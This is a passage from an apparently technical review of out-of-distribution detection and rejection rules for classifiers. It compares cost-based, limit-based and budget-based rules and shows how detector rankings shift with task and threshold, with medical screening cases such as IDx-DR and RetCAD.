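The cost-based rule counts e₂ against every answer to an OOD input, even a correct one. That makes sense for eczema, but not for the mole that the classifier recognised in the new camera's photograph. If the clinic counts that photograph as OOD, the rule will reject it too readily. If the clinic counts it as in-distribution, the estimates of r and g must hold for pictures unlike those in the training set.

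*Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids the choice by comparing the densities of correctly and wrongly classified inputs instead. An input is suspicious if it looks more like those the classifier gets wrong, whatever kind of shift produced it. This suits a user who wants to avoid wrong answers. But it has no separate penalty for answering OOD inputs, so the city clinic could no longer treat a confident diagnosis of a table top as a worse error than confusing a mole with a wart.

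The rule also assumes that a rejection always costs e₁, as if a review were equally useful for every photograph. Some photographs are so blurred that nobody could do better than the classifier. Paplhám and colleagues separate r into the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer, A, and the avoidable remainder, E, which they call regret. For a user with limits on both risk and regret, they prove that the best score is

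(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x), with λ between ½ and 1

With λ = ½, this gives the same order as Chow's rule. With λ = 1, only avoidable loss counts. Suppose a blurred photograph has A = 0.40 and E = 0, and a sharp one has A = 0.05 and E = 0.35. Both have r = 0.40, so Chow's rule treats them alike, but a dermatologist working from the photographs alone can improve on the classifier's answer only for the sharp one.

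To measure regret, Paplhám and colleagues needed data sets in which many people had labelled each picture. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per picture, r and E ranked the pictures almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), so a user there would gain little from distinguishing them. On Treeversity#6, a set of plant pictures, the correlation was only 0.52 for networks trained on the full range of people's answers. Regret probably matters most with a good classifier, because little of its remaining loss is avoidable.

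### Limits instead of prices

Many users will not be able to assign values to e₁, e₂ and e₃. Franc and colleagues note that the costs are often measured in different physical units. The clinic would have to express staff minutes, patients' worry and delayed cancer treatment on one scale.

Industrial users, whose costs are at least all in money, have trouble too. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares detectors that look for faults in short stretches of machine data. If κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed faulty stretch, the cost per faulty stretch is

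(1 − recall) + κ · recall · (1 − precision) / precision

Here, recall is the share of faulty stretches detected, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The detector ADANN costs less to use than its strongest rival only if κ, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, is above 0.52. According to the paper, real maintenance costs depend on when the first alarm comes, whether repeated alarms during one fault cost extra, and what an intervention on the machine involves. A user who doesn't know κ exactly may still be able to say whether it is above or below 0.52.

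For users who cannot go even that far, Franc and colleagues replace the three costs with two limits. The user states the smallest acceptable share of ordinary inputs accepted (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the largest acceptable share of OOD inputs accepted (the FPR). The task is then to minimise the selective risk within both limits. The best rule has the same form as before:

accept x if r(x) + μ · g(x) < λ

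The limits determine the weight μ and the threshold λ (not the λ in the regret score), so by setting them the user is still choosing how to order the inputs, though less visibly. The limits can also be impossible to meet together, as they were for method C, so a user who sets them without checking what the detector can achieve may get no rule.

Their other version sets a minimum precision, here the share of accepted inputs that are ordinary, instead of a maximum FPR. Precision is closer to what a user experiences, but it depends on π. A detector that accepts 80% of ordinary inputs and 20% of OOD ones has a precision of 99.7% where 1% of inputs are OOD, 97.3% where 10% are, and 80% where half are. It would meet a 95% precision requirement in the first two cases but not in the third.

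### A budget for rejections

Narasimhan and colleagues start from the limit that a clinic is most likely to know, which is how many photographs its staff can review. The user sets a budget b for the share of all inputs that the system may reject, and a number c between 0 and 1 for the importance of OOD inputs. The system then has to

minimise (1 − c) · P_in(accepted and wrong) + c · P_out(accepted), subject to P(rejected) ≤ b

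P_in is a probability among ordinary inputs, and P_out is a probability among OOD inputs. The solution again compares a weighted sum of r and g with a threshold. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate r and g once, try a range of weights and thresholds, and keep the best combination that stays within the budget.

The cost c also has to account for how often OOD inputs arrive, because P_out ignores their frequency. The main experiments use c = 0.75 and test sets that are half OOD, so accepting an OOD image counts as three times as bad as mislabelling an ordinary one. At a clinic where 1% of photographs are OOD, the same c would make it about 300 times as bad. A clinic that copied this setting would use most of its reviews to catch rare OOD photographs, such as those of table tops.

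Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, object to a limit on total rejections because it makes the best rule depend on π, which is usually unknown and often changes. They would have the user set t, the smallest acceptable share of ordinary inputs accepted, and α, the relative importance of accepting OOD inputs. The score then has an explicit formula without π:

r(x) + α · t / (1 − α) · g(x)

π can still matter to the user. If the number of OOD photographs doubles, the harm from answering a fixed share of them also doubles, so a clinic that wants to minimise total harm has to raise α. The formula is independent of π only for a user whose requirements are about rates within each group.

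The two kinds of limit also have different effects when the share of OOD photographs rises. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary photographs and 80% of OOD ones, and 1,000 photographs arrive. If 1% are OOD, the staff have about 58 photographs to review. If 20% are OOD, they have 200 to review. A limit on rejected ordinary photographs allows this increase. A budget of 60 reviews prevents it, but then the system must answer at least 140 of the 200 OOD photographs. A clinic with a fixed number of staff needs another way to handle such days, for example by turning the classifier off.

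Some recent work makes limits easier to enforce. In *Distributional regression with reject option*, Dombry and Zaoui (2025) use unlabelled inputs to set the rejection rate of a method that predicts numerical quantities. The method controls the rate for any data distribution, provided the inputs used to set it resemble those that arrive later. A user needs labels to control the risk on accepted inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims to use a limited sample to jointly certify that risk and the share of inputs accepted. Earlier methods guaranteed only the risk, for one target fixed in advance.

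Other systems set the weights without user input. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) deals with tasks such as face recognition, where a system can accept a stranger, confuse two enrolled people or turn an enrolled person away. The method calculates a separate risk for each error and adds them in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the sum is the probability that the decision is wrong, as in Chow's rule. The method also adds a penalty for poor images, because a blurred picture of an enrolled person can look like a clear picture of a stranger.

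Erlygin and colleagues write that the weights can be read as relative costs, but they choose the weights by searching for the combination that best ranks errors on validation data. A bank and a gym with the same data would therefore get the same weights, even if letting in a stranger were a more serious error for the bank.

### Where the density ratio comes from

All of these rules need g, and the training data is not enough to estimate it. In their later paper, Franc and colleagues prove that no method that has to work for every possible OOD distribution can learn a near-optimal rule from in-distribution data alone. More photographs of moles, warts and melanomas would not help, because they contain no information about whether the next OOD input will be a tattoo or a table top.

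A detector that uses only training data must therefore rely on an assumption about where strange inputs occur. For example, if they were spread evenly over all possible inputs, g would be high wherever training inputs are rare, and distance from the training data would be a reasonable substitute for g. The detector could still succeed under such an assumption, but the theorem implies that nobody can check the assumption without data from where the detector will be used.

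Both research groups turn to the stream of photographs that the clinic receives anyway. Nobody has to label them. Narasimhan and colleagues train a second network to tell this stream from the training data, which yields an estimate of m(x), the density of x in the stream divided by its density in training. Since the stream is a mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs,

m(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x), so g(x) = (m(x) − (1 − π)) / π

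They find π from inputs that are certainly not OOD, for which g is zero and m equals 1 − π. If m averages 0.90 on these inputs, 10% of the stream is OOD, and a photograph with m = 2.9 has a density ratio of 20.

A wrong estimate of π can change g a great deal. If the clinic took π to be 5% instead of the correct 10%, the same photograph would have a density ratio of 39. The cost-based rule cancels most of this error because it multiplies g by π/(1 − π). The product is 2.2 when π is 10% and 2.1 when it is 5%. The formula with α has no such factor, so the full error passes into the score. In this respect, an unknown π is less of a problem for a user who can name costs than for one who chose the formula that leaves π out.

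The method treats any input more common in the stream than in the training data as OOD. Images of moles from the new camera would get a high density ratio even if the classifier recognised all of them.

POSCOD, a later method by Franc and colleagues, also learns g from an unlabelled stream. They tested it with ImageNet as the ordinary data and α = 0.5, and averaged the combined risk over all values of t. With the SSB-hard images as outliers, this average was 6.4% for POSCOD, 14.3% for the learned density ratio alone and 17.5% for the softmax baseline. Combining the softmax score with ASH instead of the learned ratio gave 18.7%, slightly worse than softmax by itself, so the formula alone did not help here. The improvement depended on learning from images in the stream, half of which were outliers from the same collection as those in the test.

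The OOD photographs a clinic receives in the future may not resemble those it has already collected. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the effect of such a change, using CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data. They compared a rule that learned the density ratio g from a stream containing OOD images with rules that combined the softmax score with an existing OOD score and needed only ordinary data. When the OOD images in the stream came from the same collection as the test images, the learned rule did best on five of seven collections. When they came from a different collection, one of the rules that used only ordinary data did best in seven of ten tests, even though 90% of the stream was OOD. A density ratio learned at one clinic may therefore work less well at another than a detector built without any OOD photographs.

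## Does the best detector change with the requirement?

In theory, users who weigh errors differently can need inputs ranked in different orders, as the village and city clinics did. In practice this might not matter, because if one detector were better than the others at everything, every user should choose it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that changing the detectors' task can reorder them a great deal, but that changing only the performance measure usually leaves the top detector among the best.

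### A different job

Paplhám and colleagues took 14 methods that estimate a classifier's uncertainty and ranked them on four tasks: OOD detection, selective prediction, regret, and active learning. Selective prediction means rejecting inputs so that few of the remaining answers are wrong. The regret task is to find the avoidable part of the classifier's error. Active learning means choosing which inputs a person should label so that developers can retrain the classifier.

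The table shows how closely some of the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Data | OOD detection and regret | Selective prediction and regret |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.96 |
| DCIC (plankton, trees and others), median | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL (ages of faces) | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | 0.92 |

The medians cover only five of the eight data sets in DCIC, because on the other three, two training runs did not produce reliably similar regret rankings. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings from two runs correlated at 0.93, so chance differences in training cannot explain the low agreement with OOD detection.

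A clinic that wants few wrong answers on ordinary photographs needs a detector that is good at selective prediction. On CIFAR-10H, ranking detectors by selective prediction gave nearly the same order as ranking them by regret, and the regret ranking was only weakly related to the one by OOD detection. If the figures describe the same rankings, selective prediction and near-OOD detection can correlate at no more than about 0.45, so a ranking by OOD detection would be a poor guide for this clinic. Guérin and colleagues had seen something similar when one of their six monitors stood out only after they scored it by errors.

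The evidence is less decisive than the lowest correlations suggest. With 14 methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlation also depends on how regret is calculated. For the photographs, the table uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With two other losses, one of which simply counts wrong labels, the correlation between OOD detection and regret on CIFAR-10H rose to between 0.22 and 0.53. On the face data, the two rankings agree moderately well.

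The disagreement would remain even if the methods estimated uncertainty perfectly. Paplhám and colleagues built an artificial problem in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data. The best score for avoiding errors rejected inputs where the data were noisy, the best for OOD detection rejected inputs where training data were scarce, and the best for regret rejected inputs where the fitted curve was wrong.

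Changing the requirement from avoiding all errors to avoiding only the avoidable ones made much less difference. The exception was Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC data sets, where the correlation fell to 0.25 for networks trained on the full range of people's answers but was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per picture. Only 23% of the remaining error was avoidable in the first group, compared with 59% in the second. This fits the idea that regret matters most with a good classifier, although one data set is weak evidence.

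If the clinic also wants to send its most suspicious photographs to a dermatologist so that the company can retrain the classifier on them, it might need yet another method. The rankings by active learning and by regret correlated at 0.18 on CIFAR-10H and close to zero elsewhere. On DCIC, even choosing photographs by their true regret was usually no better than choosing them at random. A photograph that the classifier handles badly can be so unusual that learning its label barely helps with any others.

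### A different summary score

Users with the same task may measure success differently, one by performance over all thresholds and another by performance at a single threshold. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) checked how much this matters in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 20 detectors in 48 cases, combining four kinds of trained network, four training data sets and three groups of outliers (near, mid and far). In each case, they used a statistical test to find a top group of detectors whose average ranks were too close to tell apart.

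The detectors were ranked first by AUGRC, which averages the risk from undetected failures over every possible level of coverage, and then by FPR95, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The detector ranked best by AUGRC was also in the top group under FPR95 in 40 of 48 cases (83%). This share was 75% for near outliers and 88% for mid and far outliers. The top groups averaged 4.1 detectors under FPR95 and 2.5 under AUGRC, so switching to the fixed threshold mostly produced more ties.

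This is good evidence that the measure matters less than the job. A detector picked at random would be in a group averaging 4.1 out of 20 only about a fifth of the time. But a detector in the top group is not necessarily the best at that threshold, and larger groups are easier to get into. The other members also changed a good deal. Of the detectors in at least one of the two top groups, on average only 39% to 47% were in both, depending on the outliers.

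The result also varied with the training method. Deep Gamblers training lets a network assign part of its prediction to abstaining instead of to a label. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier combined FPR95 with AUROC, the overlap with the AUGRC group was 14% to 26% for networks trained this way, compared with at least 41% for the others. They had also tuned the detectors' settings for AUGRC, so a user who tuned them for a fixed threshold might find that a different detector performs best.

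The same experiments support the finding of Paplhám and colleagues that the best detector can change with the task. On ordinary images, the detectors that best found the classifier's wrong answers used its probabilities. For near outliers, the best detectors on VGG-13, an image network, were usually two scores based on the raw outputs before softmax. Changing the metric had less effect, since the detector with the best AUGRC usually also did well on FPR95.

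Results are similar for detectors of unusual patterns in data such as sensor readings. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) compared how different measures rank six detectors. The average agreement was 0.684 on Kendall's scale, which means that two measures put about 84% of detector pairs in the same order. Yet even among the measures that the paper recommends, the top detector depended on the measure for 63% of the data series. The paper treats this figure as only indicative because it compared so few detectors. A change in the top detector also matters little to the user if the top two are nearly tied.

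### A different review budget

A user may instead start from the share of inputs the system can reject. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) varied this share for two classifiers of internet traffic. One separates malware from harmless traffic, and the other recognises eight kinds of application traffic. Both use only the size and direction of the data packets. Adding unknown kinds of traffic to the test cut the malware classifier's accuracy from 98% to 73% and the application classifier's from 94% to 74%.

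The researchers then added detectors. ODIN makes a small change to each input and rejects the input if the classifier's confidence is low afterwards. GradBP calculates how much each input would change the network if training continued, and rejects those that would change it a lot. The table gives accuracy on the traffic that the system accepted.

| Task | Share rejected | Accuracy: ODIN / GradBP | Unknown traffic caught: ODIN / GradBP |
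|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | 10% | 79 / 79% | 31 / 30% |
| | 30% | 87 / 93% | 66 / 82% |
| | 50% | 87 / 99% | 75 / 98% |
| Which application | 10% | 79 / 78% | 21 / 20% |
| | 30% | 90 / 87% | 70 / 59% |
| | 50% | 96 / 93% | 92 / 84% |

A user who can reject 10% of traffic has no reason to prefer GradBP or ODIN. If the user can reject more, GradBP is better for classifying malware and ODIN is better for classifying applications. The rejection limit therefore determined whether the choice mattered, but the ranking of these two detectors reversed only when the classification task changed.

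The detectors tied at 10% on the malware task partly because a budget that small leaves little room for them to differ. The reported rates imply that about a quarter of that traffic was of unknown kinds, so even a perfect detector with a 10% budget could catch only about 40% of the unknown traffic.

The rejection budget does change which detector is best when the comparison includes K+1, the third method, which gives the classifier an extra label for unknown traffic and trains it on examples. On the malware task, K+1 rejected 23% of traffic, reached 94% accuracy and flagged only 2% of familiar traffic. GradBP had to reject 30% to reach 93% accuracy, and it flagged 12% of familiar traffic. A user with a budget of 25% would probably choose K+1, but one with a budget of 50% would choose GradBP, which reached 99% accuracy, because K+1 has no threshold to adjust.

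However, Meiri and colleagues gave K+1 an advantage that most users could not, by training it on traffic from the same collection that supplied the unknown traffic in the test. It might do much worse on malware from elsewhere. Their comparison also covers only three methods, so it shows that a budget can change the choice of method but not how often it does.

### A new threshold for every test set

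The clinic has to set its threshold before it knows what the next photograph will show, whereas researchers running a benchmark can set a different threshold for each collection of outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise the usual evaluation methods for not adequately reflecting this difference.

The severity of the problem depends on which version of FPR95 researchers use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, sets the threshold on in-distribution images, so it stays the same for every set of outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) sets the threshold to catch a fixed share of the outliers, so it changes with each set.

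Suppose the clinic's detector catches 95% of tattoos at a threshold of 0.70, which flags 2% of ordinary photographs. To catch 95% of eczema photographs, the threshold has to fall to 0.28, which flags 30% of ordinary ones. A benchmark that averages the two results would report a false-alarm rate of 16%, but the clinic cannot catch 95% of both at that rate. It will miss much of the eczema if it uses 0.70, and 30% of ordinary photographs will be false alarms if it uses 0.28.

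Setting the threshold on ordinary images avoids this problem, but the clinic's ordinary photographs may not look like the benchmark's. When Averly and Chao set the threshold this way for the standard ResNet50, it flagged about a third of sketches. A clinic with a new camera could likewise get far more flags than the company promised.

AUROC cannot show whether a good threshold is easy to find. If every ordinary photograph scored 0.50 and every outlier scored 0.51, AUROC would be a perfect 100%, but a tiny shift in the scores could ruin the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises scores that lie close together. For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the two error rates over every threshold *t*:

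AUTC = ½ · ∫₀¹ [false-alarm rate at t + miss rate at t] dt

"False alarm" and "miss" here refer to the input's origin, and a lower AUTC is better. The average false-alarm rate over all thresholds equals the average score of the ordinary inputs, so the formula simplifies to

AUTC = ½ · (1 + average score of ordinary inputs − average score of OOD inputs)

In the 0.50 and 0.51 example, AUTC is 0.495, close to the 0.5 that a detector gets if it gives both groups the same average score. For the clinic's ten photographs, the average scores are 0.275 and 0.65, so AUTC is 0.31.

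The formula also shows that AUTC depends on the scale of the scores, which is a weakness. Suppose the company divides every score below 0.50 by ten and moves every score above 0.50 nine-tenths of the way towards 1. The photographs stay in the same order, so AUROC stays at 87.5% and the clinic can choose the same sets of photographs to flag. But AUTC improves from 0.31 to 0.22.

The gap around the threshold now looks much wider, but the detector is no more robust. If a photograph's old score drifted from 0.49 to 0.51, its new score would jump from 0.049 to 0.951. Distance detectors have a related problem. Their scores have no natural upper limit, so they must be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, and one extreme outlier can push the other scores close together.

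AUTC also gives equal weight to every threshold, including those that no user would choose. It still scores detectors on how well they separate inputs by origin. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which applies OOD detection to arc welding, notes that AUTC ignores whether the classifier labelled the ordinary inputs correctly. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers therefore gains little from replacing AUROC with AUTC. Fixing a threshold on one set of data and testing it on another, as Shafaei and colleagues did, would be more informative.

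### An alarm that comes too late

The threshold matters even more when an alarm has to come quickly. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then recorded 20 flights with each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps to raise the alarm.

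They calculated FPR95 with a new threshold for each fault, chosen to catch 95% of the faulty steps. AUROC and this version of FPR95 picked the same detector for eight of the nine faults. To measure delay, they gave each detector one threshold based on normal flights, as its owner would have to. For the harder faults, the detector with the best AUROC was often not the one with the shortest delay, as the table shows for five of the nine faults. Brackets give AUROC and the average delay in steps.

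| Fault | Detector with the highest AUROC | Fastest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features (0.999; 0.1) | Same detector |
| Stuck engine control | Density (0.919; 45) | Mahalanobis distance (0.889; 32) |
| Movements suddenly scaled up | Dynamics model (0.927; 297) | Time-series features (0.899; 27) |
| Movements gradually scaled up | Dynamics model (0.869; 326) | Time-series features (0.799; 81) |
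| Delayed readings | Dynamics model (0.697; 323) | Time-series features (0.533; 73) |

The dynamics model predicts the spacecraft's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and a large prediction error suggests that something is wrong. The time-series detector summarises recent readings by features such as their average and variability. Over all nine faults, the dynamics model had the best average AUROC and FPR95, but it was the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps. The time-series detector was a close second on FPR95 (0.384, against 0.378 for the dynamics model), with a delay of 49 steps.

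Mittag and colleagues trace the slow alarms to the dynamics model's threshold, which they set at the highest score in a held-out sample of normal flights. For movements that suddenly scaled up, some threshold would have caught 95% of faulty steps while flagging 17% of normal ones, but the detector did not use it because finding it requires examples of the fault. This threshold problem explains how the detector could have a good FPR95 and still raise its alarm late in the same experiment.

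The delays do not prove that the dynamics model is inherently slow. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold, which allows more false alarms, and an alarm raised by chance soon after the fault began would count as a fast detection. If 1% of normal steps exceeded a threshold at random, the first false alarm would come after about 100 steps on average. The time-series detector's 73-step delay on delayed readings may be partly due to such chance alarms, since its AUROC there was barely better than chance. A fair test would set each detector's threshold to produce the same number of false alarms per normal flight.

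The case for the time-series detector is stronger for movements that suddenly scaled up. Its AUROC was almost as high as the dynamics model's, and its alarm came 270 steps sooner. An operator who needed time to take over would have good reason to choose it, at least with these thresholds. But the results come from one simulated spacecraft and one trained program, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other systems.

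Mittag and colleagues also found that the choice of normal data can make the wrong detector look best. A detector based on how quickly similar flight paths diverge had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the researchers compared readings after the fault with earlier ones. But its score tends to rise late in a flight even when nothing is wrong. When they compared faulty flights with normal flights at the same moment in the flight, its AUROC fell to 0.539.

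### The same requirement with another network

Two users with identical requirements may still need different detectors, because their classifiers and outliers differ. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments with VGG-13, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on near outliers, but detectors that measure direction or distance to a class boundary often did better on far ones. A far outlier can look like a confident prediction if its feature vector is unusually long, and measuring only the vector's direction avoids this. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, another type of image network, the best detectors were different again.

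Paplhám and colleagues found less change between near and far outliers, with the two rankings correlating at 0.92 on CIFAR-10H and 0.74 on the face data. The findings are compatible because the top methods can change places even when the rankings of all 14 methods correlate highly. The two experiments also compared different methods, so neither shows how much the distance of the outliers matters in general.

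Users rarely know which outliers they will receive, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors using only information from the classifier. They measured how tightly its features cluster by class and how well those features align with its output weights, then used both measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors. They fitted the prediction on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector.

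That comparison favors the shortlist, which contained about eight of the 22 detectors and was scored by whichever turned out best. Random shortlists of the same size also beat the single detector. The predicted shortlist reduced the remaining gap by a further 36% for near outliers and 65% for far ones. But random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers. A clinic that received such a list would still have to test about eight detectors with its own classifier and photographs.

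## What do medical users and regulators require?

A hospital uses a detector to protect another task, such as outlining a tumour or deciding which patients need a specialist, and its requirements are mostly about that task. It wants to know how many sick patients the whole system will miss and how much work the system will create, and the detector matters only as far as it changes those numbers.

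### Scoring a missed scan by its consequences

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, turned this idea into a score. It applies to detectors that guard a segmentation network, a program that outlines a structure such as a tumour in a scan. An outline can be partly right, so they measure its quality with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). Their score, Expected Performance Drop (EPD), is

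EPD = average over all OOD scans of (S₀ − S(x)) · a(x)

S₀ is the network's average Dice score on ordinary test scans, and S(x) is its Dice score on scan x. a(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it flags it. The threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary scans. A lower EPD is better.

Suppose the network averages 0.80 on ordinary scans and scores 0.78, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.10 on four unfamiliar ones. One detector flags the first three and misses the last, so its EPD is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. Another flags only the last two, so its EPD is (0.02 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.01. If detectors are judged by how many unfamiliar scans they flag, the first is better because it misses one and the second misses two. EPD ranks the second higher because the scan the first detector missed had a useless outline.

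Vasiliuk and colleagues trained one network to outline lung nodules in CT scans and another to outline vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours on a nerve near the ear, in MRI scans. The five CT tests used scans from other scanners, artificially warped scans, head scans, liver scans, and scans of patients with COVID-19. The six MRI tests used scans from other scanners, scans of patients with a brain cancer, scans of healthy people, and scans with three kinds of artificial damage. The table gives the averages for seven detectors and for no detector.

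| Detector | CT: EPD | CT: AUROC | MRI: EPD | MRI: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity histogram | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Singular values of features | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| G-ODIN | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| MOOD-1 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.29 | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
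| No detector | 0.38 | – | 0.05 | – |

On the MRI tests, the entropy detector ranked last by AUROC, slightly worse than chance, and first by EPD. It accepted many unfamiliar scans, but the network outlined most of them well. G-ODIN ranked third by AUROC, yet the hospital would have done slightly better with no detector. This can happen because a flagged scan counts as zero, so flagging a scan that the network would have outlined better than average adds nothing to the detector's score.

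Even so, the simple histogram detector had the best AUROC on both kinds of scan and came within about 0.01 of the best EPD on both. A hospital that chose it by AUROC would have done almost as well as one that chose by EPD, which fits the earlier finding that a new measure changes the overall ranking more than it changes which detectors are at the top.

The detectors' order changed again when Vasiliuk and colleagues ranked them by the number of falsely marked nodules on the CT scans instead of by Dice score. The ensemble now did best, and MOOD-1 fell from first to sixth. They also retrained the network on artificially altered scans. The retrained network without a detector marked fewer false nodules than any other combination of network and detector, so a hospital that wants few false nodules might do better to improve the network than to add a detector.

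EPD still leaves out some of what a hospital would want to know. Somebody has to outline each flagged scan by hand, and EPD does not account for that work. EPD is also an average, so one scan with a drop of 0.70 counts the same as 35 scans with a drop of 0.02 each, though a surgeon planning an operation would not treat those as equivalent.

### The first authorised screening system

Screening for diabetic retinopathy is the best-documented case of a requirement that a regulator helped to set. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight each year to this disease, which damages the retina. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina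 and gives a result without a doctor's review. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

IDx-DR has two parts. One checks whether the four photographs show the right area and are good enough in focus, colour and exposure, and the other looks for disease. Like an OOD detector, the quality check stops inputs on which the diagnosis may be unreliable, though it is not an OOD detector in the narrow sense. Its threshold determines how many patients get no result.

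Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. With input from the FDA, they set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the system flags) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of other patients whom it clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

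The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not prove that sensitivity exceeds 85%. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. As with a non-inferiority margin, the limit the test must rule out matters more than the headline figure. A clinic that needs a sensitivity of at least 85% would want a larger trial.

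The system gave no result for 33 of 852 patients (3.9%) because their images were poor, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The trial's success depended on sensitivity and specificity among patients who got a result, so a higher share of patients without one would not in itself have made it fail. Counting the ten as missed lowers the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%, while counting them as referred raises it to 88.0%.

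### One system, three sensitivities

That choice made little difference in the trial because refusals were rare, but it made a very large difference at a German diabetes centre. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with eye examinations by ophthalmologists in 1,716 patients there. Staff did not dilate patients' pupils before taking photographs. IDx-DR refused 25.5% of patients because of image quality, and another 7.8% had no photographs or an incomplete set.

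Among patients who got a result from IDx-DR, sensitivity was 90.2%, slightly better than in the trial. If everyone without a result counts as missed, it falls to 52.7%. If the centre sends all of them to an ophthalmologist, the same figures imply a sensitivity of 94.2%. IDx-DR has no single true sensitivity, because the figure depends on how the centre handles patients without a result.

Referring patients who get no result is safe but expensive. The centre would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them only because the system had given no result. The refusals probably had more to do with the patients' pupils than with the software. In the American trial, 23.6% of patients needed drops to dilate their pupils before the system could read their photographs, which is close to the share refused in Germany. A buyer who writes the trial's sensitivity into a contract therefore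 also has to follow the trial's procedure.

Poschkamp and colleagues ran a second program, RetCAD, on the same photographs. It gives each eye a severity score from 0 to 5, and the centre can choose the threshold for referral. Under the manufacturer's mapping, a score above 2 means at least moderate disease. After seeing their results, Poschkamp and colleagues recommended referring everyone who scored above 0.1. The table is based on the assumption that the centre also refers patients without usable photographs.

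| System | Patients referred | Severe cases missed | Moderate cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 | 16 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 | 67 |
| RetCAD, centre's threshold | 766 | 2 | 13 |

RetCAD's AUROC for finding more than mild disease is 0.915 at either threshold. The new threshold catches 11 more severe cases but adds 397 referrals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ophthalmologists are available, and Poschkamp and colleagues suggest that poorer countries might refer only severe disease. They chose the threshold on the same patients they used to test it, so it will probably perform somewhat worse on new patients.

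### What refused images cost

In Thailand, about 200 retinal specialists serve some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for review, and a reply can take ten weeks. Google built a system that was meant to give a result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it, and found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required.

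MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It told the patients whose images it rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses lost time retaking pictures and were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no disease.

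A refused patient also loses the benefit of a quick answer. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a trial in Rwanda in which attendance at referral appointments was 51.5% among patients referred immediately and 39.6% among those who waited for a human grader. A clinic that counts a refused patient as safely referred is therefore too optimistic.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a study of patients seen in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safeguard, regional specialists also reviewed every image. The clinics referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. Reviewing every image reduces the risk of missing disease, but it uses the specialists' time that the software was meant to save.

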